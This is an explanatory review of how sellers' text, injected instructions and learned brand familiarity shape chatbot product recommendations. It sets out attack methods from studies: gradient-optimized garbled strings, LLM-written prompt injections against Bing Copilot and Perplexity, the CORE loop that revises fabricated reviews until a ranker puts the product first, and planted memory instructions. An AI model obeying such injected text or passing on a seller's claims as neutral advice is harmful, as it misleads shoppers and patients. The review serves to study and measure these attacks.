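# How promotional text in training and retrieval data biases the product recommendations of language models

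## How a model comes to recommend a product, and where promotional text enters

Chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, now answer many of the shopping questions that people used to type into a search engine. A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, using probabilities it learned from an enormous amount of existing text. Someone who asks a chatbot "which face moisturizer should I buy?" gets a few named products with reasons, rather than a search engine's page of links. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) reports that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT to find, understand and compare products.

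Sellers write much of the text that these answers are based on. Promotional text is text that someone writes or places to get a product chosen, whether or not its claims are true. It includes manufacturers' product pages and forum comments that marketing agencies post under invented names. Such text can reach a model through its training data or through pages that the system fetches just before answering.

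### From question to answer

Given the moisturizer question, the system either runs a web search or answers without one. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) tested three engines on shopping questions drawn from Italian search data, with web search switched on. GPT-5.5 searched in 98% of calls, Perplexity's Sonar in all of them and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 44%. These rates depend heavily on the set-up. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a critical survey of 45 studies, cites an audit in which 57.8% of ChatGPT runs involved no search. Without a search, the answer comes from model memory, meaning what the model can say from its trained weights alone.

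If a search runs, the model writes the query. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries and sends them to a search provider. "Which face moisturizer should I buy?" might become a query about creams for dry skin, or one that includes two or three brand names. GPT-5.5 writes its first query before it has retrieved any pages, so any brand in that query that the user did not mention must have come from model memory.

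The system then retrieves web pages or listings and adds their text to the model's input, beside the question. Few sources make it into an answer; Monaco and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 per answer for GPT, 5.3 for Gemini and 9.0 for Perplexity, which returns everything it retrieves. Sellers' text can enter most easily at this stage, since the retrieved pages may include the brand's own site, a shop's listing or a "ten best creams" article. It can also enter indirectly. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Choice on the Internet* relays a complaint from two editors of the independent site HouseFresh that many publishers recommend products they never tested and just paraphrase marketing copy and Amazon listings. HouseFresh competes with those publishers for readers, so it is not a neutral source, but if the complaint is even partly right, an article that looks like a review may be a paraphrase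 of the seller's text.

OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how merchants can also send product feeds and promotions directly to ChatGPT, as Target, Sephora and other retailers already do. When choosing what to show, ChatGPT considers prices and product descriptions from merchants, other third-party content, and "model responses generated by ChatGPT before it considers any new search results", according to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*. The same help page warns that OpenAI does not verify reviews and ratings. OpenAI says its separate shopping research feature avoids "low-quality or spammy sites" and reads product pages directly. Product pages are themselves promotional, so screening out spam still leaves plenty of promotional text.

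The language model then acts as a ranker, putting the candidates in order. This step matters separately from retrieval because a product can be retrieved and still not appear prominently in the recommendation, as the project page for *Controlling Output Rankings in Generative Engines for LLM-based Search* (2026) points out.

Finally, the model writes its reply, naming some brands and linking to some pages, which need not belong to those brands. In 36.2% of the brand mentions that Monaco and colleagues checked against the returned sources, the brand's name appeared only on third-party pages. A moisturizer company can therefore get into an answer through sites it does not own.

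Martinez writes the chance that an engine cites a given page as a product of three probabilities:

P(cited) = P(search runs) × P(page retrieved, given a search) × P(page cited, given retrieval)

Suppose a model runs a search for 90% of queries, 5% of those searches return a certain brand's page, and the model cites the page in 40% of the cases where it is returned. The model then cites the page for 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.4, or 1.8%, of all queries. A rewrite of the page that doubled the last factor would raise the citation rate from 40% to 80% in an experiment that gives the model the page, but would raise the overall rate only from 1.8% to 3.6%. Most of the evidence that Martinez reviewed concerns that last factor, so it shows much more about what text does once the model has it than about whether a search would have returned the page.

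### What training leaves in the model

Model memory comes from training, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the developer runs the model over a vast corpus and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting each next piece of text. OpenAI says it trains its models on publicly available internet content, material from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. If one brand appears repeatedly in pages about dry skin, the model becomes more likely to name that brand when discussing the subject. Learning to predict text does not by itself separate a dermatologist's remark from the brand's own copy, so a developer who wants that distinction has to filter or label the corpus. Sellers can therefore influence recommendations through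 pretraining as well as retrieval, though pretraining is slower and its effects are much harder to trace.

After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example requests paired with good answers. Preference training follows, using pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?* describes the combination as "human demonstrations and preference comparisons". One preference training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the pairs directly to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, while keeping the model close to its starting point. Sellers do not normally write the examples or mark the pairs, so their influence at this stage would have to be indirect, for instance if the people or models marking the pairs favoured answers that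 name familiar brands.

A model can recognize a product but rarely recommend it. Martinez reports a preprint by Sharma on 112 startups, in which ChatGPT recognized 99.4% of the products when the question named them, but mentioned them in only 3.32% of the queries that asked for a type of product. For Perplexity, the figures were 94.3% and 8.29%. This is a single study of two systems, but it shows why testing whether a model recognizes a moisturizer is of little use in predicting whether it will suggest that moisturizer to a shopper.

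### Four kinds of promotional text

Inserted text is text that someone adds to a product's page or listing to raise the product's rank. It ranges from garbled strings that look like noise to a person but shift the model's output, to fluent arguments for the product. It is meant mainly to influence the ranking step.

A rewrite changes how a page presents a product without changing the product itself. If the rewrite is fact-preserving, it alters the style or structure but keeps every factual claim and adds none. Monaco and colleagues enforced this by keeping every number, holding the length within 15% of the original and having a second model check that no fact had been added or removed. Plenty of commercial rewriting is less strict. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is any editing or publishing of content so that an AI system mentions, cites or ranks it more prominently. Aggarwal and colleagues,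 who introduced the term, included methods that add quotations and statistics, and Martinez notes that there was no strong requirement that these additions be true.

Companies also publish ranked lists that put themselves first, usually on their own blogs under titles like "best platforms for small business." These lists are meant to influence both retrieval, because the title resembles the query a chatbot is likely to send, and ranking, because the page supplies a finished order that the chatbot can copy.

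Brand mentions spread across many sites, in articles, forums and other people's lists, are the most diffuse kind of promotional text. No single page has to be persuasive, because the aim is for the name to appear often enough that some mentions end up in retrieved pages now and perhaps in a training corpus later.

None of these is inherently dishonest. Martinez proposes four tests for telling optimization from manipulation: whether the facts and their qualifications stay true, whether statistics and reviews are verifiable, whether the page avoids hidden commands to the model, and whether it discloses its commercial intent and treats competitors fairly. Reordering the paragraphs of a moisturizer page will generally pass, but an invented customer testimonial fails. Self-ranking lists are harder to judge because a visitor to a company's blog can see who published the list, while someone who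 reads only the chatbot's summary may not.

### The practice so far

Shopify, which sells software for online shops, has ranked itself first in at least 60 lists on its blog, according to The Atlantic's *Your Search Results Are Getting Sloptimized* (June 2026). The project-management company ClickUp has published nearly 300 such lists about its own field, and the design platform Figma at least six. Shopify declined to comment and ClickUp did not respond. A Figma spokesperson told the magazine that the lists help people understand what Figma does and how it compares with other tools.

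The Atlantic reports that links from ChatGPT account for less than 0.5% of traffic across the 6,500 publishers in the ad network Raptive. That is ruinous for a site that depends on visits, but Shopify's motive is to have the chatbot name it, which can help the company even without the visits.

Agencies also sell this service. According to the Medill Spiegel Research Center, First Page Sage, whose clients include Rodan + Fields and U.S. Bank, has roughly 70 web pages that promote the agency to AI platforms as superior in one industry after another. Its chief executive, who has a commercial interest in the claim, says the platforms trust such a page if the criteria are good and it seems a little scientific. The New York Times' *Why AI chatbots are the new influencers brands must woo* describes the trade's routine work as running test queries, analysing the results and recommending improvements.

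Some companies target the assistant's saved notes about its user instead of web pages. Products also call these notes "memory", but they are separate from the trained weights. Schneier (2026), in *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, quotes investigators who found more than 50 different planted instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries. Each told the assistant to favour the company in later answers.

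This evidence shows that sellers try to influence models' recommendations, but it is harder to say whether they succeed. When The Atlantic's reporter asked ChatGPT for the best way to set up an online storefront, it listed Shopify first and included Shopify's own rankings among its citations. But Shopify is also one of the best-known companies in its business, so ChatGPT might well have listed it first without reading any rankings.

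There are cleaner demonstrations, mostly on subjects with little competing text. *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (The Tyee, 2026) describes how the BBC journalist Thomas Germain wrote a blog post about winning a fictional hot-dog-eating contest, after which ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews presented him as the world's best hot-dog-eating tech journalist. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite, and four tools picked it up within a week. The researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no such effect. SEOJuice, a vendor in the trade, likewise says that answers to new queries with little coverage are the easiest to change, and that established brands with broad coverage are harder to displace. By that account, recommendations for face moisturizer,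 a very widely covered subject, should be harder to influence.

Google says it has already cracked down on low-quality lists that promote certain brands, The Tyee reports. According to SEOJuice, Google explicitly extended its spam policies on 15 May 2026 to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search*, an analysis of more than two million citations, found that AI systems cited self-serving lists 30% less from one month to the next. A single monthly drop is weak evidence of a lasting change, and Seer is an agency that sells advice on the subject.

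### Advertising that the operator sells

Advertising sold by the chatbot's operator differs from a self-ranking list or an inserted argument. With advertising, the operator supplies the incentive, through its instructions to the model or the placements it sells, whereas the list or argument comes from a third party whom the operator may be trying to keep out. Google brought ads to its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began a pilot in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). Models do respond to operators. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier study in which most of 23 leading models, when softly nudged, recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's product results are not ads and that it keeps the two separate. The distinction between operator and third party is less clear in a scheme that Manic (2026)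 reports in *Shopify Now Lets Stores Pay The Company Behind Your AI Shopping Agent*. Shopify pays the company behind an AI shopping agent 0.3% of orders for promoted products, and stores can add more. The seller's money then gives the operator an incentive to promote the product, without any need for persuasive text.

### Two views of what decides the answer

One view is that the seller's text determines the recommendation. The ranker cannot try the product, so it gives weight to the claims in its input. In support, Martinez cites experiments in which planted text sharply raised how often commercial systems recommended a product. The other view is that the recommendation is determined by what the model learned about brands in training. Training has already made some names far more likely than others, and the fetched pages mostly supply reasons for a choice the model would have made anyway.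 Supporters of this view can cite Monaco and colleagues, who found that engines favour widely searched-for brands about equally with web search on and off.

The Shopify answer fits both views, as do most answers observed from outside, because well-known brands also tend to have the most text about them. Separating the two influences takes experiments that vary either the brand name or the text while holding the other fixed. Both influences may be real, in which case the dispute is over how many places a good paragraph can raise a product in the ranking, and whether it can put an unknown cream above a famous one.

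It is harder to establish where a model's standing preferences come from. A model may favour a brand because its training corpus contained a lot of that brand's marketing, in which case its recommendations are partly the effect of promotional text written years earlier. The preference could instead come from independent reviews or from the later stages of training. A preference is also not necessarily a bias. Some brands are famous because their products work, and a model that ranks them highly may be giving sound advice, whether or not its reasons are good. The source of a preference matters for remedies too, since filtering promotional text out of fetched pages does not change a preference already in the weights.

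## The case that a seller's text decides the recommendation

The argument that a seller's text decides the recommendation starts from the fact that the model can't try the products it compares. A shopper who reads on the maker's own page that a cream smooths skin in seven days can be skeptical, knowing that the maker profits from the sale, but the model may take the claim at face value.

Text can also influence a ranker without the model treating it as a claim about the product. A model receives the user's request, the operator's instructions and the fetched pages as one sequence, and it does not reliably separate the parts it should obey from the parts it should only read. A seller can exploit this by writing text that gives the model orders, which researchers call a prompt injection. The ranker's answer also depends on every word of its input, including the seller's, so a seller with enough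 computing power can use a program to search for words, even meaningless ones, that make its product the most likely answer.

### Optimizing text against a ranker

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) gave an early demonstration of that kind of search in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*. They wrote a catalogue of ten fictitious coffee machines, each with a description, price, customer rating and a few other details. They gave it to Llama-2, an open model from Meta, with a request for an affordable coffee machine. Llama-2 almost never listed one of the machines, the $199 ColdBrew Master.

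They then added inserted text to the ColdBrew Master's entry and optimized it. Optimizing text against a model means choosing a number that measures how far the model is from the desired answer, then changing the text step by step so that the number falls. In this case the number was

L(s) = −log p("1. ColdBrew Master" | request and catalogue, with s inserted)

where s is the inserted text and p is the probability that Llama-2 starts its list with that product. The text began as a row of placeholder symbols. At each step an algorithm called greedy coordinate gradient, which other researchers had developed for getting models past their safety training, used Llama-2's weights to estimate which replacements would lower L, and swapped one in. Nothing in this process rewards making sense, so it produces a garbled string.

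Within 100 optimization steps, the ColdBrew Master went from unlisted to first. The inserted text also distorted the stated reasons for the recommendation. In one sample answer, Llama-2 described the $199 machine as relatively inexpensive, although the catalogue included a $29 French press. The $89 QuickBrew Express usually came second and never first without the added text, but optimized text moved it to the top as well.

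Both results came from a catalogue in a fixed order. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the products, the text improved the ColdBrew Master's rank in only about 40% of runs and made no difference in nearly all the rest. For the QuickBrew Express, it lowered the rank about as often as it raised it. The optimization had partly fitted the text to one prompt. Shuffling the list at every step of the optimization made the text much more robust, but a seller would have to know to do that.

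The method also needs the model's weights, which sellers do not have for ChatGPT or Gemini. The coffee machines were fictitious, so Llama-2 had no training data about them. This isolates the effect of the text, but it also made the ColdBrew Master easier to promote, since it had no famous brand to compete with.

### Early tests on deployed search products

Two papers from June 2024 extended the tests to real brands and to search products that people were using. In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) collected manufacturers' pages for eight brands of each of 50 kinds of product and tried to promote whichever brand ranked lowest. A second language model wrote the inserted text and revised it using the resulting rankings, while the program kept the most successful versions. The method doesn't require access to the ranker's weights.

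GPT-4 Turbo moved the promoted product up by 5.00 places on average, 83% of the distance to first place. Llama 3 70B moved it up by 6.02 places, or 96% of the distance. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo moved it up by only 3.38 places, so the more capable OpenAI model was easier to manipulate. Pfrommer and colleagues then put the texts written for GPT-4 Turbo in copies of the product pages on their own web server and gave the addresses to Sonar Large Online, a Perplexity model with web access. The promoted products rose by 2.89 places, a little over half the distance, even though nobody had tuned the texts for that model.

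The same paper also measured how the models rank products without manipulation, by mixing names and pages so that one tablet's page text described a rival tablet. GPT-4 Turbo's rankings depended far more on the product name than on the page. It ranked the Samsung tablet highly with every page except that of Chuwi, a little-known brand whose page lowered the rank of almost any name paired with it. Yet inserted text moved the Chuwi tablet from the bottom of the ranking to consistently first.

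This is mixed evidence for the view that a seller's text decides the recommendation. It shows that a seller's words can override a model's preference for a brand, but those words were prompt injections, and ordinary marketing copy had little effect on the same model. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may make them sensitive to anything that resembles an instruction, wherever it appears in the input. If so, a developer could in principle fix the problem without making the ranker better at judging claims.

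Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested Microsoft's Bing Copilot with invented cameras on web pages they had built. When two invented cameras competed, an injection on one camera's page made Copilot 2.5 times as likely to recommend it as the other. When invented cameras competed with real ones from companies such as Nikon and Fujifilm, Copilot recommended the invented camera in 34.0% of answers without the injection and 59.4% with it, compared with 57.9% for the real cameras. The injection cancelled the advantage of an established name but did not put the unknown camera clearly ahead.

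The requests in these tests named the cameras and specified which site Copilot should search, which no ordinary shopper would do. Nestaas and colleagues chose this design partly to keep their fake products out of other people's search results. In one test without such specific requests, they put a footnote on their laboratory's GitHub page stating that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. This changed the answers of both Copilot and Perplexity to general questions about the laboratory, but the page already ranked near the top for such questions.

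Some of their other results come closer to ordinary advertising. In a test where models chose among plugins (third-party add-on tools), calling a news plugin the best on the internet did not help it. Highly exaggerated claims about the plugin or its competitors helped, even without an instruction to choose it. Echoing the wording of the user's request also helped. The promoted camera was the only one in the answer 36% of the time when the injected text closely matched the request, and at most 9% of the time otherwise. Sellers can do this legitimately by guessing how shoppers phrase their questions, and conventional search optimization encourages it.

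If one seller gains this way, rivals have a reason to copy. With four competing listings, Nestaas and colleagues found that a seller did better by injecting text whatever the others did, but that the sellers as a group got fewer recommendations as the practice spread. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller's best move leaves all of them worse off. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers reached through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything once several pages contained injected text. An experiment with a single manipulator therefore overestimates what sellers would gain if they all did the same.

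### Text revised after each ranking

The highest success rates come from CORE, a method Jin, Chen and colleagues describe in *Controlling Output Rankings in Generative Engines for LLM-based Search* (February 2026). Its test set covers 200 products in each of 15 categories. For every product, the researchers collected the top ten results from Amazon's search, with names, prices, descriptions and ratings. They gave each list to a language model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 or Grok-3) to rank, and always tried to promote the item that came last.

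CORE appends one of three kinds of text to the last product's listing. The first is a garbled string, optimized much as in the coffee-machine experiment but on a small open model that stands in for the real ranker. The other two are fluent: a reasoning version that reads like a shopper weighing the options and choosing this product, and a review version that recasts that argument as a past-tense account by a buyer who compared it with the alternatives.

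For the fluent versions, CORE works in a loop:

1. A language model drafts an argument for why the ten products should come out in the desired order.
2. The program adds the draft to the target's listing and asks the ranker to rank all ten.
3. A second model compares the result with the desired order and revises the draft if they are too far apart.
4. The loop repeats until the two orders are close enough or the budget of attempts runs out.

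With the best type of text, the last product reached the top five in 91.4% of cases, the top three in 86.6% and first place in 80.3%. Without added text, it never reached the top five, although random ordering of the ten products would put it there half the time. The models were mostly copying Amazon's order. The first-place figure is more impressive than the top-five figure because random ordering would put the product first only 10% of the time.

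Jin and colleagues describe the contest between text and list order with an equation:

log P(product k comes first) = f(T, q) − λk + c

Here k is the product's place in the retrieved list, f(T, q) is a score for how well its text T suits the request q, λ is the penalty for each place further down, and c is a constant. If λ were 0.5, the tenth product's penalty would be 4.5 larger than the first's, making it about 90 times less likely to be recommended with equally good text. Inserted text would have to raise f by 4.5 to make up the difference. The equation has no separate term for what the model has learned about a brand. The brand's name is part of T, so f combines any preference for the brand with the effect of the seller's prose.

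Much of CORE's advantage over earlier methods probably comes from the feedback. The researchers tested other teams' methods on the home and kitchen category, but generated those texts with Llama-3.1-8B and then transferred them to the four commercial models. The table gives the share of cases in which the promoted product came first.

| Type of inserted text | Model used to produce it | GPT-4o | Claude 4 |
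|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized string, after Kumar and Lakkaraju | Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5% | 33.5% |
| Prompt injection, after Pfrommer and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0% | 34.5% |
| CORE, garbled string | Llama-3.1-8B | 33.0% | 34.0% |
| CORE, reasoning | the ranker itself | 81.0% | 83.5% |
| CORE, review | the ranker itself | 79.0% | 82.0% |

All three texts made on the small model succeeded about a third of the time, whether they were noise or commands. The two that the ranker's own model wrote and revised succeeded about four times in five. The comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback, since the more successful texts are also fluent arguments. A fairer test would give every method the same number of attempts on the same ranker. Feedback should still matter a great deal, because a seller does not know in advance which argument a given ranker will favour. If one draft in five puts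 the product first, a seller who writes a single draft has a 20% chance of success. A seller who can test eight drafts and keep the best has a chance of 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, if the drafts succeed independently. Revising each draft after seeing the last result should raise the chance further.

CORE also benefits from normally using the same model to write the text and rank the products. Success rates fell when the researchers wrote and revised the text with models other than the ranker, and a mismatch in the revising model lowered them more than one in the drafting model. The drop was smaller for review texts than for reasoning texts. A plausible explanation is that a model tends to produce arguments that it also rates as probable, so its reasoning text resembles the reasoning it would use when ranking. Sellers can arrange this match fairly easily, because the popular chatbots are open to everyone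 and GEO agencies already routinely run test queries.

However, the loop tunes each text to one request and one list of ten products, and a seller cannot know which nine rivals the next shopper's search will return. The coffee-machine text lost much of its effect when only the order of the products changed. Fluent arguments may lose less of their effect than garbled strings do when the list changes, but 80.3% is best read as the success rate of a seller who can test the text on the exact list in advance.

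Jin and colleagues also tested the three types of text against each other by attaching one to each of the top three products. In one arrangement, the product with the garbled string was listed first, the one with the reasoning text second and the one with the review text third. GPT-4o ranked the review product first in 58.0% of runs, the reasoning product in 38.0% and the string product in 4.0%, so fluent text easily outweighed list order here. But only one product can come first, so when every seller uses the best available text, sellers gain nothing on average.

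The review text describes a purchase that nobody made, so it may work partly as fabricated evidence. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tests that effect separately, with made-up endorsements and popularity claims of three strengths. Simpler additions can matter too. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that appeals to authority, marketing language and popularity claims significantly affected how reliably models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose products in an online-shopping test.

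### Labelled drug advertisements

The experiments so far disguise the seller's text or turn it into a command. A study from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026, used real, clearly labeled drug advertisements. The researchers tested 12 models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 33 clinical cases written by physicians (Shryock, 2026, *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*). Each case came either alone or directly after an advertisement for one of the possible treatments, with the same patient details and options.

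Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. The net gain of 12.6 points equals about a fifth of the answers that went to another option without the advertisement. The effect varied widely, and in four cases models went from never choosing the advertised drug to choosing it every time.

Labeling text as an advertisement evidently does not stop it from influencing a model. Shryock reports that only 29.9% of a subset of free-text answers mentioned the advertisement, while a larger share repeated its information or claims. A patient could therefore read the drug company's argument without learning where it came from.

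The advertisements often shifted recommendations among treatments that were all clinically appropriate, but they did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or clearly worse drugs. This suggests a narrower claim, that promotional text decides the recommendation when the options are close and has less influence when the model has good reason to reject the product. Many shopping decisions are between close options. A dozen moisturizers may suit dry skin equally well, for example, so a small promotional effect could determine which ones a shopper hears about.

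It is less clear which part of the advertisement had the effect. Comparing an advertisement with no advertisement does not separate the effect of the drug company's claims from the effect of the drug's name appearing just before the question. A neutral paragraph that mentioned the same drug would help separate the two. If that paragraph changed choices just as much, it would suggest that the effect came from the drug's prominence in the input rather than from persuasion.

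The result also does not show that chatbots are already steering patients toward particular companies. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review of commercial influence on such systems, found only two studies of the question in consumer health, and neither demonstrated systematic commercial steering. Two studies are too few to rule it out, but they don't establish that the effect an advertisement has when an experimenter places it in the input also occurs in everyday use.

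### Short lists, older models and pages already retrieved

The ranking experiments used short lists of ten coffee machines, eight brands or ten Amazon results. Such short lists are partly realistic, because chatbots usually cite fewer than ten sources in an answer. But one retrieved article can name twenty products, and a shop's catalogue can hold thousands. In CORE's equation, the penalty grows with every place, so text that lifts the tenth item to first might do little for the fortieth. The penalty may not keep growing at the same rate over such a long list, however.

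The models are also old. Llama-2 and GPT-4 Turbo are several generations behind, and even CORE's rankers predate the GPT-5.5 that Monaco and colleagues tested. Developers have had time to respond since Nestaas and colleagues told the affected companies about their results in March 2024, and Microsoft acknowledged the problem and began building protections. But defences against injected commands might not stop a fluent argument, because the ranker is supposed to consider what the pages say about the products. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that stronger models might be easier to manipulate because they read documents more carefully. The drug study is more recent and found a much smaller effect than CORE did, but it used ordinary advertisements that nobody had tuned to the models, so the smaller effect is little evidence that newer models resist better.

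The largest gap in this evidence is retrieval, because in nearly all of these experiments the researchers made sure that the seller's page reached the ranker. CORE starts from products already in Amazon's top ten, so its success rates bear only on the last factor in Martinez's formula, what happens once a search has returned the page. Pfrommer and colleagues found preliminary evidence that their injections barely changed a page's embedding, the list of numbers that a search system uses to match a page to a query. Inserted text may therefore have little effect, good or bad, on whether a search returns the page.

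Thomas Germain's hot-dog post for the BBC got through the whole process on live systems, without an optimized string or a list assembled by a researcher. But it had almost no competition. A similar post about the best face moisturizer would first have to outrank the shops, magazines and manufacturers competing for that query.

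## The case that the model's memory of brands decides the recommendation

Most experiments with inserted text give the ranker a finished list of products, but a chatbot answering an open question must first come up with names. In its strongest form, the memory view is that names learned in training decide the answer at every stage, and a seller's text has only a small effect. The model produces those names when a shopper asks the question and writes them into its searches, so the pages that come back are largely about the same brands. When it ranks the pages, it gives more weight to a familiar name than to good writing.

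Monaco and colleagues published the fullest test of this view in November 2026. They separate two effects. Brand popularity bias is the tendency to mention or cite widely searched-for brands more often than others. They measured it by observing deployed engines, where a famous brand differs from an obscure one in many ways besides its name. Brand familiarity bias is the rank a page gains from carrying a brand name familiar to the model when the content is otherwise equal. They measured this in an experiment that changed only the names.

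### Popular brands with and without web search

Monaco and colleagues audited deployed engines with 80 Italian shopping questions, 20 each on insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport. None of the questions names a brand. A typical question is which motorbike liability insurance to choose. GPT, Gemini and Perplexity answered each question ten times under every combination of web search (on or off) and buyer information (none or one of three short profiles), for a total of 19,200 answers.

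The analysis covers the 1,176 brands that at least one engine mentioned five or more times in a sector. The measure of a brand's popularity is how often people in Italy search for its name on Google. Monaco and colleagues fitted a straight line to the brands:

mention rate = a + b × log₁₀(1 + v)

The mention rate is the percentage of answers that name the brand, v is its monthly search volume, and a and b are constants. If a brand's search volume is ten times higher, b more answers per hundred name it. The slope b was 0.87 with web search off and 0.89 with it on, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.03 to 0.07. A brand with 100,000 searches a month therefore appears in nearly two more answers per hundred than a brand with 1,000.

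Two answers per hundred is a lot in this setting. The average brand in the least popular fifth appeared in under 1% of answers, and the average brand in the most popular fifth appeared in 1.2% to 5.3%, depending on the engine. The rates are low partly because each sector's questions cover many products, and few brands sell them all. With search on, the engines mentioned and cited brands in the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand.

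On average, the slope is nearly the same with search on or off. This is the main evidence that retrieval does not correct the model's preferences, since a correction should make the slope flatter. However, some individual slopes changed a lot. For insurance, searching raised GPT's slope from 0.71 to 1.52. Perplexity almost never named an insurer from memory, and its slope rose from 0.06 to 0.97. For sport, Perplexity's slope fell from 0.79 to 0.45.

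Gemini's overall slopes (1.34 without search and 1.37 with search available) are weak evidence, because Gemini searched in fewer than half of the calls where it could. The slope was only 0.95 in the calls where it did search, but this comparison is not controlled, because Gemini determined when to search.

Equal slopes could also come from retrieval. The web has many pages about popular brands, so an engine with no memory of any brand might still favour them. Perplexity's insurance answers seem to be an example. Popular brands may also sell a wider range of products. Adidas makes both running shoes and padel rackets, so it can be a sensible answer to more questions than a specialist brand. Monaco and colleagues suggest that future audits compare recommendations with an inventory of products on the market, which would help to settle this.

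A brand can be popular in the market and still be left out of a model's recommendations. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) listed competing brands, mainly from market data, to see which ones the models left out. They then asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with web search off, for brands in five categories. Some large brands never appeared, including L.L.Bean for hiking jackets, Craftsman for cordless drills and Philips for coffee makers. Salience, a market-research measure of a brand's prominence, predicted recommendations poorly. Viking did well with a salience score of 70, while the models almost never recommended Disney Cruise Line, which scores 111.

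Malthouse and colleagues compared five measures of a brand's visibility and found that Google search interest best predicted its prominence in the answers. Monaco and colleagues also used search volume, and their results agree. The finding points to a bias towards brands that people look up, which is narrower than a bias towards big or famous brands. The correlation does not show that searches cause recommendations, since interest in a product could drive both.

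### Known brands in the first search query

The clearest sign that GPT draws on its memory of brands during a search is its first query, which it writes before retrieving any pages. Monaco and colleagues measured what share of the brands in GPT's answers had already appeared in that query. In Travel, the share was 7% for the least popular fifth of brands and 45% for the most popular fifth. In Insurance, it rose from 1% to 8%.

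A query that contains a cruise line's name tends to return the company's own pages and articles about it. The model can then recommend the company and link to those pages, so the recommendation looks to the reader like a conclusion drawn from sources.

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, found the same pattern in a different market. They asked a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano, 651 questions about home internet in the United States. For each question, they recorded which brands the model would recommend without search and which queries it wrote when it could search. The model included a brand in its queries in 67% of cases where it had named that brand from memory for the same question, and in 11% of cases where it had not.

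They also found that when the model mentioned a brand the question had not named, no cited page named that brand in 46% of cases. That seems to conflict with Monaco and colleagues, who found the brand's name in at least one returned source for 95.5% of GPT-5.5's mentions. Apart from the difference in models, the main reason is probably that the two teams counted different pages. Chen and Koudas report that the engine consults about 26 pages per question and cites about three, so a brand's name can easily appear on a page that the model read but did not cite. A missing citation is therefore only weak evidence that a name came from memory.

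A model can mention a brand from memory, but the engine will link to the brand's page only if its search has retrieved that page. Chen and Koudas checked 22,315 cited addresses, and the engine's own search had returned every one of them.

Monaco and colleagues found that when the model answered the same question twice, it named more similar brands if its search queries were more similar. This contradicts their own prediction that, if brands came mostly from memory, the answers would name similar brands even when the searches differed. On GPT, the overlap in brands rose almost as steeply with query similarity as the overlap in sources did (slopes of 3.57 and 4.10). Brand names inside the queries explain only a little of this, since the slope for brands was still 3.05 after the researchers removed those names. Search results evidently affect which brands the model names, even if popular brands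 start with an advantage.

That advantage also shrinks in markets where the model recalls few brands. Chen and Koudas repeated their analysis for small vendors of software for architecture and construction firms. The OpenAI model could name the vendors they tracked for only 2% to 16% of questions, and it put brands in 3% of its queries, compared with 28% for home internet. When the answer cited a third-party page that named a vendor, the odds that the answer named that vendor were 39.7 times higher, compared with 4.2 times higher for home internet. The case for memory is therefore much stronger for moisturizers or broadband than for specialist software.

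### Why a buyer profile weakens the bias

Monaco and colleagues put a three-sentence profile before some questions, describing the buyer's stage of life, experience with the product and attitude to price. One profile describes a parent of young children who has only recently taken up sport and wants to spend as little as possible. The slope on popularity was 0.98 without a profile and 0.80 with a basic profile of a buyer on a tight budget. Changing that buyer's attitude to price gave a slope of 0.85. Changing the stage of life or experience instead gave 0.89, which was not significantly different from the slope without a profile.

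This is probably because a question without a profile tells the model little beyond the product category. "Which running shoes should I buy?" fits every running shoe, so the model gives the most probable names. A budget rules out some of those names and makes others more relevant. The profile also changes the search. In three of the four sectors, at least one search query contained a price word in 86% to 96% of calls with the tight-budget profiles, compared with 25% to 46% of calls without a profile.

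Malthouse and colleagues saw a similar effect with web search off, so different search results cannot be the whole explanation. Craftsman never appeared when the request was simply for a cordless drill, but it appeared in 35.4% of answers when the request described a buyer, such as someone who builds things at weekends after watching tutorials. L.L.Bean rose only from zero to 5.4%. When the researchers used phrases from the brands' own marketing, Craftsman appeared in 81.3% of answers and L.L.Bean in 88.5%. Both brands were already in the models' memory, but the simple request rarely brought them up.

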